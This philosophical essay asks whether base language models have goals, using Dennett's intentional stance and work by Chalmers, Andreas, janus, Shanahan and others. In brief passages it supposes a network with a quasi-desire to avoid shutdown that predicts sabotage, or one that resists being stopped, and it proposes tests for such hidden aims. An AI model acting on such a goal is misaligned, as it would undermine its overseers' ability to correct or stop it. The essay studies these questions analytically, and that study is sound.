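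No goal singles out random behavior, because random behavior is a mixture of deterministic behaviors that would all serve the goal equally well. Suppose a base model continues a prompt with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If "yes" served its goal better, the model should always choose it. If both serve the goal equally, the goal cannot explain why the split is 70 to 30. Greedy decoding makes the same network deterministic, so some goal does single out its behavior. It would be odd if a base model acquired a goal because someone changed a setting in the sampling program, so having such a goal cannot be what matters.

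Systems with limited abilities are an exception, because random behavior can be uniquely optimal for a system without memory. McGregor and colleagues show this in their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), using a version of the following puzzle. A driver has to take the second exit from a road, but the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. If he exits with probability *p* each time, he succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at one in four, when he exits half the time. The exception does not fit base models well, because a model has the preceding text in its input and the randomness comes from the sampling program.

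Different beliefs can fit a system's behavior even when that behavior is completely known. McGregor and colleagues describe a system that cannot tell whether it succeeded on its first step. If it did, it is now in environment X, where action A would bring success again. Otherwise it is in Y, where only action B brings success. X is nine times as likely as Y, but a system that wants to succeed at least once should still choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. One interpreter can say the system thinks it is probably in X but doesn't care about succeeding again, while another can say it is sure it is in Y. No observation of its later behavior could decide between these interpretations.

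In standard utility theory, the different utility functions that fit an agent's preferences are simple rescalings of one another. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, by contrast, very different kinds of goals can fit the same system. They say the framework also lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, because it cannot yet rank one attribution above another. They suspect that limits on a system's abilities could provide a way to rank them.

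These results undermine attempts to show that a base model has a goal by showing that its behavior is optimal for one. They are less of a problem for Dennett, who requires the most predictive interpretation rather than any that fits, because most of the attributions that make the theorems true could not be used to predict anything.

### Lookup tables and remote control

The remaining objection concerns systems that would pass any test of prediction. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins with what the two sides have said so far and prints the next line. The machine could pass for an intelligent person, but Block judged it to be only as intelligent as a toaster.

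None of the replies that dealt with the thermostat work for Block's machine. A list of its contents would be astronomically long, and a description of its apparent beliefs and desires would be far shorter. The intentional stance would predict what the machine will say, on any subject, better than any other method a person could use. By Dennett's criterion, the machine therefore has beliefs and desires. Many philosophers find that absurd, and the machine is the best counterexample to premise 1 of the argument about base models.

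One answer is that nobody could build the machine. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point in a conversation, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> sensible sequences of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Any real system that behaves so well must produce its replies in a way that needs far less storage. Dennett argues more generally in *True Believers* that his criterion looks shallow but severely constrains how a genuine believer can be organized inside.

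This answer works fairly well for base models. A model with a trillion parameters cannot store a reply to every prompt, so its success on new prompts must come from something other than lookup. But it can memorize famous passages, and completing "Twinkle twinkle" from memory is no evidence of a goal. Tests of the criterion should therefore use prompts unlike anything in the training text. The word-pair table is a lookup table, but it is small enough to build because it ignores everything except the last word, which is also why its behavior never comes close to meeting the criterion.

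The answer is weaker as a defense of the criterion itself. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible, and the size of the universe seems to have nothing to do with what a belief is. A defender of Dennett can accept that the machine has beliefs or add a requirement about what happens inside a system. Some AI safety researchers prefer definitions with such a requirement, on which a goal-directed system considers possible plans and chooses among them by the value of their outcomes. Block's machine, the thermostat and the word-pair table would not qualify. But these definitions require an account of what counts as considering a plan inside a neural network, which is hard to give even for a brain. Prediction alone would also no longer settle whether a base model has goals.

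The philosopher Christopher Peacocke gave a related example in *Sense and Content* (1983). A body looks and acts like a person, but a computer on Mars controls it by radio, using an enormous list of what a typical human would do in each situation. The intentional stance predicts the body's behavior very well, yet it seems wrong to say that the body believes anything.

A defender can reply that we should interpret the body and the computer together as one system. This is plausible when the controller is a person, since we attribute a puppet's apparent desires to the puppeteer. But when Peacocke's list is in control, this reply brings back the problem of Block's machine. The example is still useful because base models also raise the question of which system to interpret. The network supplies probabilities, a separate program draws the tokens, and a person may have written most of the text.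 If a completion shows an aim only because the prompt did, that aim is poor evidence of a goal in the network. The word-pair table doesn't raise this problem, because its output loses the prompt's subject after one word.

### Over-attribution and quasi-beliefs

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretivism is too permissive when applied to language models. Interpretivism is the view that a system has a mental state if one can interpret its behavior as showing that state. On this view, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, and a robot vacuum cleaner wants to search a flat for dust. He thinks that such descriptions can account for the behavior without being true of the machine. Words like "want" come with assumptions about brains and motivation, and people's habit of attributing mental states evolved for dealing with other people, so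 it misleads them about a machine that produces fluent text.

The point about misfiring is a good reason to distrust first impressions of a base model's completions, but it doesn't show that a careful intentional prediction would fail. The charge that interpretivism attributes *too many* desires also depends on some other account of which desires are real. DeVita relies on the absence of the neural and motivational causes that living things have, but interpretivists deny that desires require such causes. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes the opposite view of ordinary usage. It treats everyday practice as a reason to attribute undemanding states such as beliefs and desires to language models, unless evidence counts against doing so, and urges more caution about consciousness.

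DeVita's substitute for desire may be the more permissive of the two. A system in what he calls a D-state matches a query against its stored information, ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal and returns the highest. If any ranking counts, the word-pair table qualifies whenever a program uses it to print the most frequent next word. Requiring the ranking to serve a goal would still leave us needing a way to tell whether the system has one.

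The philosopher David Chalmers accepts that the criterion is permissive, but uses it to define new terms. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that the language models people talk to have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire for something if interpreting it as desiring that thing makes sense of its behavior and helps predict what it will do. Interpretivists define desire itself this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-desires are real desires.

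DeVita calls the resulting explanations hollow because they might miss rich internal states that have no counterpart in human psychology. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, worries that the new terms exclude too little. ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, turned people's statements into questions. One could say it quasi-desired to know more about them, yet Congdon feels it differs from a modern language model in kind, not just in degree. He also thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a language model's beliefs are real.

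The ELIZA example is less damaging than it looks. Something that wanted to know more about a person would use the person's answers, and ELIZA hardly did. Its replies are easier to predict from its rules for rearranging sentences than from a quasi-desire to know more. If quasi-desires have to pass the same comparison with the design stance as desires, there is much less reason to attribute them to ELIZA or to the word-pair table. Without that comparison, quasi-desires are as easy to attribute as Congdon fears.

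Restating the argument about base models in Chalmers's terms could make premise 1 true by definition. Block's machine would then not be a counterexample, because it would have quasi-desires even if it had no real ones. The other two premises would need as much evidence as before, because someone would still have to find a goal that predicts a base model's completions better than its training does. The weaker conclusion might be enough for safety purposes, since a quasi-desire to avoid shutdown that reliably predicted sabotage would be as dangerous as a real desire.

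## Whether a base model wants to predict the next token

If a base model wants anything, the obvious candidate is accurate next-token prediction. This goal fits the model's continuations of recipes and court judgments as well as stories about robots, so it doesn't need exceptions for particular prompts, as a desire to avoid shutdown would. But it is hard to say what a base model with this goal would do that we wouldn't already expect from knowing how developers trained it.

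### The case for the goal

Eleni Angelou argues in *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* that a language model's goal, in a broad sense, is to model text, much as humans' goal is reproduction. She also says that a model's goal depends on the task someone gives it. Her main subject is chat assistants. In *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* (2025), she applies the intentional stance to a single conversation with a fine-tuned model and says that explaining such a model often takes a mixture of the intentional and design stances.

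The comparison with reproduction arguably counts against saying that a base model wants to predict the next token. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, but anyone who assumes that people want descendants above all else will be badly wrong about contraception. People want food, sex and company, which used to lead to descendants. *Making the "stance" explicit* repeats a similar warning by the AI researcher Alex Turner about reinforcement learning. Training may select an agent for high reward, but it doesn't follow that the agent has reward as its goal, or has any goal. Similarly, a base model need not want a low log loss just because pretraining selected it for one.

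Turner warns against inferring that a base model wants to predict the next token from the fact that it was trained to do so. The model might still have that goal, and by Dennett's criterion, whether it does depends on whether attributing the goal to it improves our predictions of its behavior.

Frankish gives the most careful account of what a language model might want, though he writes about chatbots. He starts from Dennett's rule that a system has the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People want to inform, warn and comfort one another because they are social and depend on cooperation. A chatbot has no needs that doing so would meet, so he sees no reason to attribute these desires to it. But we predict its replies better if we treat them as meaningful statements, and a speaker needs some reason to make statements.

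His solution is to attribute to the chatbot a single desire, to play a game of cooperative replies that he calls the chat game. The game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and must give answers that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Users can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. On this account the chatbot never advises or apologizes, and its only intentional action is to make a move in the game.

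Frankish also considers and rejects the idea that the chatbot's goal is to predict the next word. He had asked ChatGPT a series of questions about Balzac's wedding, including where a fan should go to see the town it took place in. We can predict the gist of all the answers by attributing to ChatGPT a desire to play the chat game and a belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. If we instead attributed a desire to predict the next word, we would also have to attribute detailed beliefs about which words follow which in that exact conversation. Frankish thinks this would be too fine-grained to be useful, and in effect the same as adopting the design stance.

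The chat game doesn't carry over to base models, so a better comparison is another of Frankish's examples, a network trained to predict the moves in transcripts of chess games by people of all abilities. He expects it to play fairly well but sometimes make an illegal move. If we attributed a desire to win to this network, we would expect it to exploit every blunder it could detect, whereas thinking about the transcripts would lead us to expect a beginner's reply in a beginner's game.

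*Making the "stance" explicit* reaches the same verdict as Frankish, but for base models. It says that thinking of them as having beliefs is very useful, but that attributing goals to them gains little, and that a "want" to minimize prediction error seems to add nothing to the design stance. A commenter on Angelou's first essay explains how the word "want" can mislead. We say that both people and thermostats "want" things, but we don't expect a thermostat to make long-term plans. Most of what we predict from a person's wants comes from our knowledge of people, and little of that knowledge applies to a text predictor.

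### Why the attribution is cheap

The mathematics of log loss makes it easy to attribute a desire for accuracy to anything that outputs probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes that token *i* will come next with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, but states the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability stated for the token that comes, so a high score is the same thing as a low log loss. By the forecaster's own beliefs, the expected score is

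$$S(p) = \sum_i q_i \ln p_i$$

Honesty is the best policy here. For any positive number *x*, ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, and the two are equal only when *x* = 1. Summing over the tokens that the forecaster considers possible,

$$S(p)-S(q)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}\le\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\right)=\sum_i p_i-1\le 0$$

So a forecaster expects a worse score from stating anything other than their actual beliefs. For example, a forecaster who believes that "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 expects a log loss of 0.61 from saying so. Exaggerating to 0.9 and 0.1 would raise the expected loss to 0.76.

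We can also run this argument backwards. If we assume that a device believes whatever probabilities it outputs, its output is always the best possible choice for something that wants accuracy. This works for a base model, for the table of word pairs, and for a wooden sign painted with "Chance of rain: 30%", which we can describe as a forecaster that wants to be accurate and always believes the chance is 30%. Like the all-purpose reward that any behavior maximizes, this kind of description fits any output, so it's useless for prediction.

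Unlike that reward, a desire for accuracy can account for a model that splits its answers 70 to 30 between "yes" and "no". The network outputs the two probabilities rather than choosing an answer, and the desire can make exactly that pair the best output.

Attributing a desire to predict the next token gives us a testable prediction only if we settle the model's beliefs before looking at its output. Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system the relevant truths that its experience has made available. A base model's experience is its training text, so it should have roughly accurate beliefs about how often tokens follow one another in text of that kind. If it also wants to be accurate, its probabilities should match those frequencies. A good base model largely passes this test, while the painted sign fails it. But this reasoning used only the training text and the training objective, and we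 can make the same prediction from them using the design stance, without mentioning beliefs or desires.

### Three goals under one name

People who say that a base model wants to predict text may have any of three goals in mind:

- **Accuracy:** giving each token the right probability, whatever the text happens to be.
- **Easy text:** bringing about later text that is easy to predict.
- **A plausible document:** producing a text that could pass for a real one.

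These goals can lead to different completions. For example, a base model might be partway through a mathematics textbook. At this point, a third of real textbooks continue with the two times table, a third with a list of dice rolls, and a third with the prime factors of a large number such as 8,051, which the model can't find.

Suppose a prompt is equally likely to be followed by a times table, a series of dice rolls, or the factors of a number that the model can't factor. A model that wants accuracy gives each continuation a probability of one third, and gets the factors wrong when the sampling program picks them. A model that wants easy text almost always produces the times table, because the number after "2, 4, 6, 8" is easy to predict, and avoids the dice rolls, because they are unpredictable. A model that wants a plausible document may produce the dice rolls, which look plausible in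 any order, but avoids the factors, because wrong ones would make the document less plausible.

A perfect next-token predictor would also produce plausible documents. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so if all of those are exactly right, sampling one token at a time produces every document as often as it really occurs. Predicting accurately and producing plausible documents require different behavior only where the model's abilities run out, as with the factors. Plausible completions in general are therefore no evidence that the model wants to be plausible. Evidence of that would have to come from the model avoiding starting things it can't finish.

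### Training on real text

Pretraining takes every token from a real document, whatever the model predicted. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing. Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) complain in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that people often confuse teacher forcing with generation.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) describes pretraining on human text as consequence-blind. The text already exists, so a model's predictions cannot change what comes later, and training does not reward the model for choosing tokens that would make the rest easier to predict.

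Caspar Oesterheld gives a small model of this in a comment on the post, and putting numbers into it shows how the incentive disappears. Suppose half of all documents of some kind continue with token A and half with token B. After A, the following token is always the same. After B, it is one of four equally likely tokens, so even the best prediction has an expected loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If the model gives A a probability of *p*, its expected loss over both tokens is

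$$-\tfrac12\ln p-\tfrac12\ln(1-p)+\tfrac12\ln 4$$

The last term, for the second token, doesn't contain *p*, so the model can't reduce it by favoring A. The total is lowest when *p* is one half, the true frequency.

Suppose that training instead replaced the real first token with one sampled from the model, then drew the second token from whatever usually follows it. The last term would become (1 − *p*) ln 4, which shrinks as *p* grows. The loss would then be lowest if the model gave A a probability of about 0.76, because the token after A is easier to predict. Ordinary pretraining penalizes this kind of steering, because the same bias would add about 0.16 to the loss on the first token and save nothing on the second.

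The same reasoning applies to avoiding the factors of 8,051. During pretraining, the model never has to continue from its own wrong answer, because the text already contains the correct factors when it predicts the next sentence. Pretraining therefore doesn't teach it to avoid them.

A growing share of training text comes from language models. janus thinks that this makes consequence-blindness only partly true, and that the effect on training is unclear. The text for any one training run may still be fixed in advance, but a model's completions can end up in its successors' training text. janus also reports that larger models often recognize that a language model is writing the text, because generated text drifts away from the kind they saw in training. Another commenter, Matt Goldenberg, was sceptical and asked for examples. Even if janus is right, recognizing machine-written text is different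 from wanting to make it predictable.

A trained model may also have a habit that its training didn't reward, so this should be tested. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes a game in which a system plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past and future selves. A system that cooperates gives up some reward now for more at the next step, so one that ignores consequences should never cooperate. The test is awkward to use on a base model because the prompt has to explain the game, and a model that then cooperates may only be continuing a text about somebody cooperative. One suggestion in the discussion is to run the test in an invented language, far enough from the training text that imitation would be an unlikely explanation.

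### Repetitive completions

Some completions look as if the model wanted text that is easy to predict. Base models, especially small ones, can get stuck in loops and repeat "I don't know what to do" until the program stops them. Once a loop is under way, the model predicts each token with near certainty.

We don't need to assume that a base model wants to predict the next token to explain why it gets stuck repeating itself. Real documents contain refrains, chants and computer logs, so a sentence that has appeared four times in a row is likely to appear a fifth time. A model that has learned this assigns a higher probability to another repeat after each one. When the model generates text, each repeat becomes part of its input and makes the next more likely.

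How long a model stays in a loop depends heavily on the sampling method. Suppose that real documents that have repeated a sentence several times repeat it again nine times out of ten, and that the model's probabilities match this exactly. Under greedy decoding, the loop never ends. Under sampling, each round has a one in ten chance of ending the loop, so it ends after ten rounds on average. Since changing a sampling setting can end the loop, the loop is poor evidence of a desire in the network.

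Small errors can also make loops much longer. If the model puts the chance of another repeat at 0.99 instead of 0.9, the loop lasts a hundred rounds on average instead of ten. Pretraining corrects this error slowly, because few real documents repeat one sentence fifty times and then stop.

A better test is to take text kept out of training and compare the probability the model gives to a first repeat, which is how a loop begins, with how often one actually occurs. If the model wanted easy text, it should overestimate the probability of first repeats, and also of counting, the alphabet and well-known prayers. If it overestimates only repeats, it more likely learned something slightly wrong about repetition.

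### Preparing for later tokens

Base models prepare for tokens beyond the next one. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of network in which the calculations at each token can use the results of those at earlier tokens. When training adjusts the network to improve a later prediction, it also adjusts the earlier calculations that fed into that prediction. janus gives the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" and starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, though the next word is almost certainly "is".

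The network has limited capacity, so it may give up a little accuracy on one token to do better on a harder one later. Pretraining therefore doesn't quite optimize for "the next token". Oesterheld thinks this trade-off comes entirely from the limit on capacity. With unlimited capacity, a model could make the best possible prediction of every token.

Researchers disagree about how much models deliberately prepare for later tokens. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes pre-caching, where a model computes something now because it will help later, from "breadcrumbs", where the computation that helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. The paper tested for pre-caching with myopic training, which stops later predictions from adjusting earlier calculations, and found little in small models such as GPT-2 but more in larger ones. janus ran similar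 informal experiments on models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and also found that myopic training reduced performance more in larger models.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that myopic training did much worse than ordinary training even in tiny models trained on children's stories. The log loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, roughly equivalent to guessing among 27 equally likely tokens rather than 13. The myopic models still learned simple grammar about as well, so preparing for later tokens seems to matter for other properties of a story.

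In Gemma 2, a much larger model from Google, Rofin and colleagues measured whether individual features of the model's internal activity mainly affected the next prediction or later ones. They also trained a simple program to guess upcoming tokens from that activity. The program relied less on the features that mainly affected later predictions, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation, at least for guesses up to five tokens ahead. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on text from a simple artificial grammar prepared mostly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held information about tokens much further ahead.

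A model can look ahead in a text without wanting to influence it. To predict a strong player's next move in a chess game, it may have to work out how the opponent will reply and what the player will do after that. It does this to predict one move, and in pretraining the players have already made all their moves, so the prediction can't affect the game.

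## Whether goals belong to the model or to the characters it writes

A base model writes about characters who have goals, whether or not it has any itself. In the story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, David gives Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. Marks and colleagues point out that to complete the story this way, the model has to take account of what Linda and David believe and want. A reader guessing the ending has to do the same, because a lukewarm reference for a friend makes little sense unless David wants the job.

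Attributing a desire therefore predicts this completion very well, but the desire is David's. If the next prompt were the start of a letter from a manager who adored Linda, the same network would continue it with praise for her, and nobody would say that the network had stopped wanting the job.

### Four candidates for having the goal

Someone who finds a goal in the story could attribute it to the network, to a character such as David, or to the implied author, the writer the text suggests, with the purposes such a writer would have. They could also attribute it to the single run of text, meaning one prompt and one completion of it.

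| Candidate | Possible goal | What the goal would help predict | Prompts it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Accurate prediction, or some hidden aim | Features that all completions share | All of them |
| Character | David wants the job | What David says and does | This story and its sequels |
| Implied author | To show how ambition spoils a friendship | What happens in the story and how it ends | Any text that seems to come from such a writer |
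| Run of text | Whatever the text so far has established | The rest of that completion | One |

David's desire lets us make detailed predictions. If the company cancels the vacancy, he should become more generous about Linda, and if she asks whether he has also applied, he should change the subject. But his desire doesn't help us predict what the model writes in a recipe, or in a story about some other David.

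Readers can use the implied author's purposes to predict events that no character wants. David hopes Linda will never find out. In a workplace drama she probably will, since a betrayal that stays secret makes a dull story. In a business ethics textbook, the story is more likely to stop before she does, followed by a question about what David should have done. The idea of an implied author also applies to texts without characters, such as a warranty or a recipe, but not to a server log, which no one wrote to achieve anything.

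A goal attributed to the network would have to help predict its output on every prompt. The goal of predicting text accurately meets this condition, but attributing it seems to add nothing to the design stance. The remaining possibilities are that the network shares the goals of its characters and authors, or that it has some further goal behind theirs.

### Writers as hidden causes of text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains how a network could learn to reproduce people's goals from text alone. He uses the belief-desire-intention model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s. A writer has beliefs *B* about the world and desires *D* about how it should be. These lead the writer to form an intention *I* to communicate something, and the intention leads to a text *U*. The probability of a text is then an average over everyone who might have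 written it:

$$P(U)=\sum_{B,D,I}P(B,D)\,P(I\mid B,D)\,P(U\mid I)$$

The network is given only the texts, but a good way to predict the rest of a text is to infer from its beginning what sort of person is writing. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe this, and to continue the text plausibly, a model needs some information about what else such a person would believe.

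Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed the statements on list A, a third believed those on list B, and a third believed everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article consisted of ten statements by one author. He trained a small LSTM, an older type of neural network, on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote what. When he sampled new articles from it, 31% were consistent with list A, 33% with list B, and 36% only with an author who believed both.

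He could also identify the type of author from the network's internal activity at the fifth statement with 98% accuracy, which is about as good as possible. If the lists are equally long and share no statements, an author who believes both will pick all five statements from the same list one time in 16, and will then look like someone who believes only that list. Authors who believe both lists write a third of the articles, so even a perfect reader would misjudge one article in 48, or about 2%.

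Andreas then set the network's starting state to its average over list A articles, and it wrote like a list A author 89% of the time. He concludes that the network can imitate each kind of author but is clearly not an agent with something of its own to communicate, because its articles contradict one another.

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found something similar in a network trained on real text. As Andreas recounts, they trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found that one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The training data didn't include the star ratings, yet this neuron's value alone was enough to distinguish good ratings from bad ones with 92% accuracy. Holding the neuron at one extreme made the network write praise, and holding it at the other made it write complaints.

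The neuron represented a reviewer's intention, but that does not make it a desire of the network. Andreas suggests that a system's beliefs depend heavily on what it has observed, whereas its desires do not, though they strongly affect what it does. The neuron's value normally depended on the review so far, so by that standard it was closer to a belief about the reviewer than to a desire to praise or complain.

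Andreas's main evidence about desires comes from questions that Stephanie Lin and colleagues designed so that the commonest answer on the internet was false. Language models of the time gave truthful answers about 38% of the time after an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who wanted to get them right, and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions themselves. A fixed desire for truth in the network would not have led anyone to expect such a large change. (Professor Smith also sounds better informed than a conspiracy theorist, so the supposed writer's desires may account for only part of it.)

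These early models often lost track of the writer. In one of Andreas's examples from 2022, the narrator says both that they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and that she always made it for them when they were a child.

### The same weights on both sides of a quarrel

Suppose a base model is continuing an exchange of angry letters between a landlord and a tenant about unpaid rent. It uses the same parameters to write the landlord's threats and the tenant's excuses. If the model itself wanted one of them to win, the other's letters should be weaker, or the other should give in sooner than a real landlord or tenant would.

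We could attribute both desires to the network, but we couldn't use them to predict anything until we knew which character's turn it was to write. Once we knew that, the character's desire alone would be enough to make the prediction.

The same problem arises for almost any goal a character pursues, because other prompts lead to characters who pursue the opposite. Dennett's criterion covers *all* of a system's behavior, and no single set of characters' desires fits everything the network writes, so those desires are not the network's own.

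This argument assumes that the network favors neither side more than its training text does, which could turn out to be false. Landlords who can afford lawyers may write better letters than tenants, and a good predictor would reproduce that difference. But if a network made tenants lose much more often than they do in real letters, and also favored property owners in novels, court reports and board games, it would be a good candidate for having a goal of its own.

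The argument also rules out only goals that come from the characters, so the model could still have goals of its own. An actor can play Hamlet one night and Claudius the next without sharing either character's aims, and still have aims of their own.

### The analogy with an actor

An actor's own goals can affect a performance. In an example from Marks and colleagues, an actor playing Hamlet could have the character call for actors to be paid more. We might predict this line from what the actor wants, but not from what Hamlet wants.

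*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard, who answers every question by rambling about the meaning of life. Callum can predict the Queen's next outburst from her desire to keep order at court, which is far easier than predicting it by studying Roberta's brain.

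Keeling and Street argue that the game can be explained with two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, without adding two more for the Queen and the Bard. Roberta's wish to keep the game going, along with her beliefs about the Queen, yields the same predictions as attributing desires to the Queen herself. The players' desires also explain things that the characters' desires do not, such as why Callum will stop playing and discuss the rules with Roberta if she does something wildly out of character.

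To be like Roberta, the network would need aims that show when the pretence breaks down. When a base model's story breaks off, the model usually continues with another ordinary kind of text, such as a reader's comment or the next chapter. Even post-trained models behave much like this outside a chat. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. Keeling and Street cite such results as evidence that the network has no unified psychology of its own, and that the design stance or the physical stance predicts it best.

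A network, unlike an actor, has no life offstage. Shanahan (2024) points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that the bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. He thinks it is misleading to speak of the beliefs of something so passive, though he means this as advice about words rather than a claim about what exists. His point seems to apply to desires too. It is not decisive under Dennett's criterion, which allows a chess computer to have beliefs and desires even though it is idle between games. But it does mean that if there were an actor behind the characters, anything it wanted would have to show up in the text.

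In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus proposed an account with no actor behind the characters. On this account, a trained predictor is a simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra, the things it simulates. The network supplies a rule for how texts unfold without sharing the characters' goals, just as the laws of physics govern people without sharing theirs. A good enough predictor could simulate competent or incompetent agents with any goals, and a better predictor need not produce more competent agents.

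Some experienced users had come to think of GPT-3, a model from 2020, as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus compared this to describing physics as an agent that cares only about moving the universe forward correctly. Such an agent would probably prefer easy roles, try to get better at playing roles, and resist being stopped. janus had seen no evidence of such behavior and saw no reason for pretraining to produce it.

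One could test whether a base model resists stopping. Developers usually mark the end of each training document with a special token, and a model that wanted to keep playing should give that token too low a probability. If the model ends its texts about as often as real documents end, attributing this wish to it doesn't help predict its output.

"Simulator" is a metaphor. It gives no predictions that "next-token predictor" doesn't, but it makes it easier to discuss David's goals without accidentally discussing the network's.

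### Improvisation and twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) combines the ideas of acting and simulation and is mainly about base models. When a base model continues a script by writing a helpful assistant's lines, the paper describes it as playing a role. If the conversation turns into a love triangle, the model is likely to play the rejected lover, because its training text contains many such characters.

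"Role Play with Large Language Models" argues that the model is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who has studied a part in advance. The model begins with a range of characters who would fit the text so far, and each new line narrows the range.

The game of twenty questions illustrates the difference. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model takes the first role, and after a dozen questions the human gives up and asks what the object was. The model names something that fits all its answers. The human then has the model generate that reply again. According to Shanahan and colleagues, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start.

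*Demystifying the oracle* presents a later classroom version of the game, a web application (2026) that lets students see that the model had no object in mind. The paper compares this with a trick version described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the object emerges only from the questions and answers.

The test can show that the model had not settled on an object, but not that it had. If a hundred repetitions give 70 cats, 20 foxes and 10 otters, the model had not settled on a cat. If all hundred give a cat, it may have settled on one, or "cat" may be by far the most likely word after those answers. Shanahan and colleagues note that it is also easy to make a model commit to an object by having it write the object down in text that the other player can't see.

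David's motives are open in the same way. We know from the text that he wants the job, but not why. If someone added "The real reason he wanted it was" and sampled many completions, the reason might be debts in some and an old grudge or a disappointed father in others. Each would fit the story, and there is no fact about which is right until one is written. An interpreter should therefore attribute to David the desire for the job but no particular reason for it.

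Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator (the base model together with the sampling program and the user's interface) has no goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". Their 20 questions example doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a performer who improvises every line may still want applause. Under Dennett's criterion, they would have to show that attributing a goal to the simulator doesn't improve predictions of its behavior.

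### Counting agents per conversation

The argument from the quarrel assumes we are looking for one agent whose desires fit every completion. Some philosophers reject this assumption. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the tendency of a model to behave very differently after small changes to the prompt. They consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One reply they think worth developing is that each session with a model produces a new agent. On this view, if someone asks for poetry on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry.

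Chalmers also counts a separate entity for each conversation. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of that conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a particular piece of hardware, and he attributes only quasi-desires to it. The announcement of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture* promised parallels with *Severance*, a television series about office workers who can't remember their home lives at work, or their work at home.

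Such an entity does not need its own computer. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on many machines around the world but is still one cart with definite contents.

Counting this way works best for chatbots, where each conversation has one artificial speaker. A base model's text may have several speakers or none. In the letters about rent, one run of text contains both the landlord and the tenant, so if the run were an agent, it would want the rent both paid and unpaid. The example of Linda and David has the same problem. We could count one agent per character instead, or treat the implied author of the run as the agent, but then the boundaries of the conversation no longer determine who has the goal.

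Counting each run separately also makes the goals less useful for prediction. The desire to win at chess helps predict only the rest of Tuesday's game, and we know about the desire only because the prompt set up a game. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves note that the goals of today's AI agents come from the user's instructions and that, without persistent memory, each session starts afresh. A character's goal in a long novel might support as many predictions as Dennett's criterion requires, but one in a three-sentence story about a reference hardly could.

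Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might guide the model's behavior across all sessions. This is plausible for assistants trained on human approval, but it fits base models badly, because they answer questions with more questions and will continue an insulting letter with more insults.

Even if each run is an agent, the network doesn't have that agent's goals. This matters for safety because later training starts from the network. By then, a chess player from an earlier run no longer exists, though the network can still produce others like it. Keeling and Street describe characters that a model could produce but hasn't as only potential minds.

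### Whether the characters themselves want anything

Keeling and Street defend the bolder view that characters that do appear in a conversation have minds. They start from Dennett's idea of real patterns. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man, Chuck, befriends a volleyball called Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and the two separately guessed at Wilson's moods, there would be no reason for their guesses to agree, and nothing the ball did could correct them. An AI character responds to what people say, so two people who expect it to refuse a request will both find out if they are wrong, and will revise their opinions in the same direction.

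In the fantasy game, Roberta's desires explain what the Queen does, so there is no need to attribute desires to the Queen as well. But Keeling and Street hold that the network has no desires that could explain what its character does. A character played by a mindless network therefore has a better claim to a mind than one played by a person.

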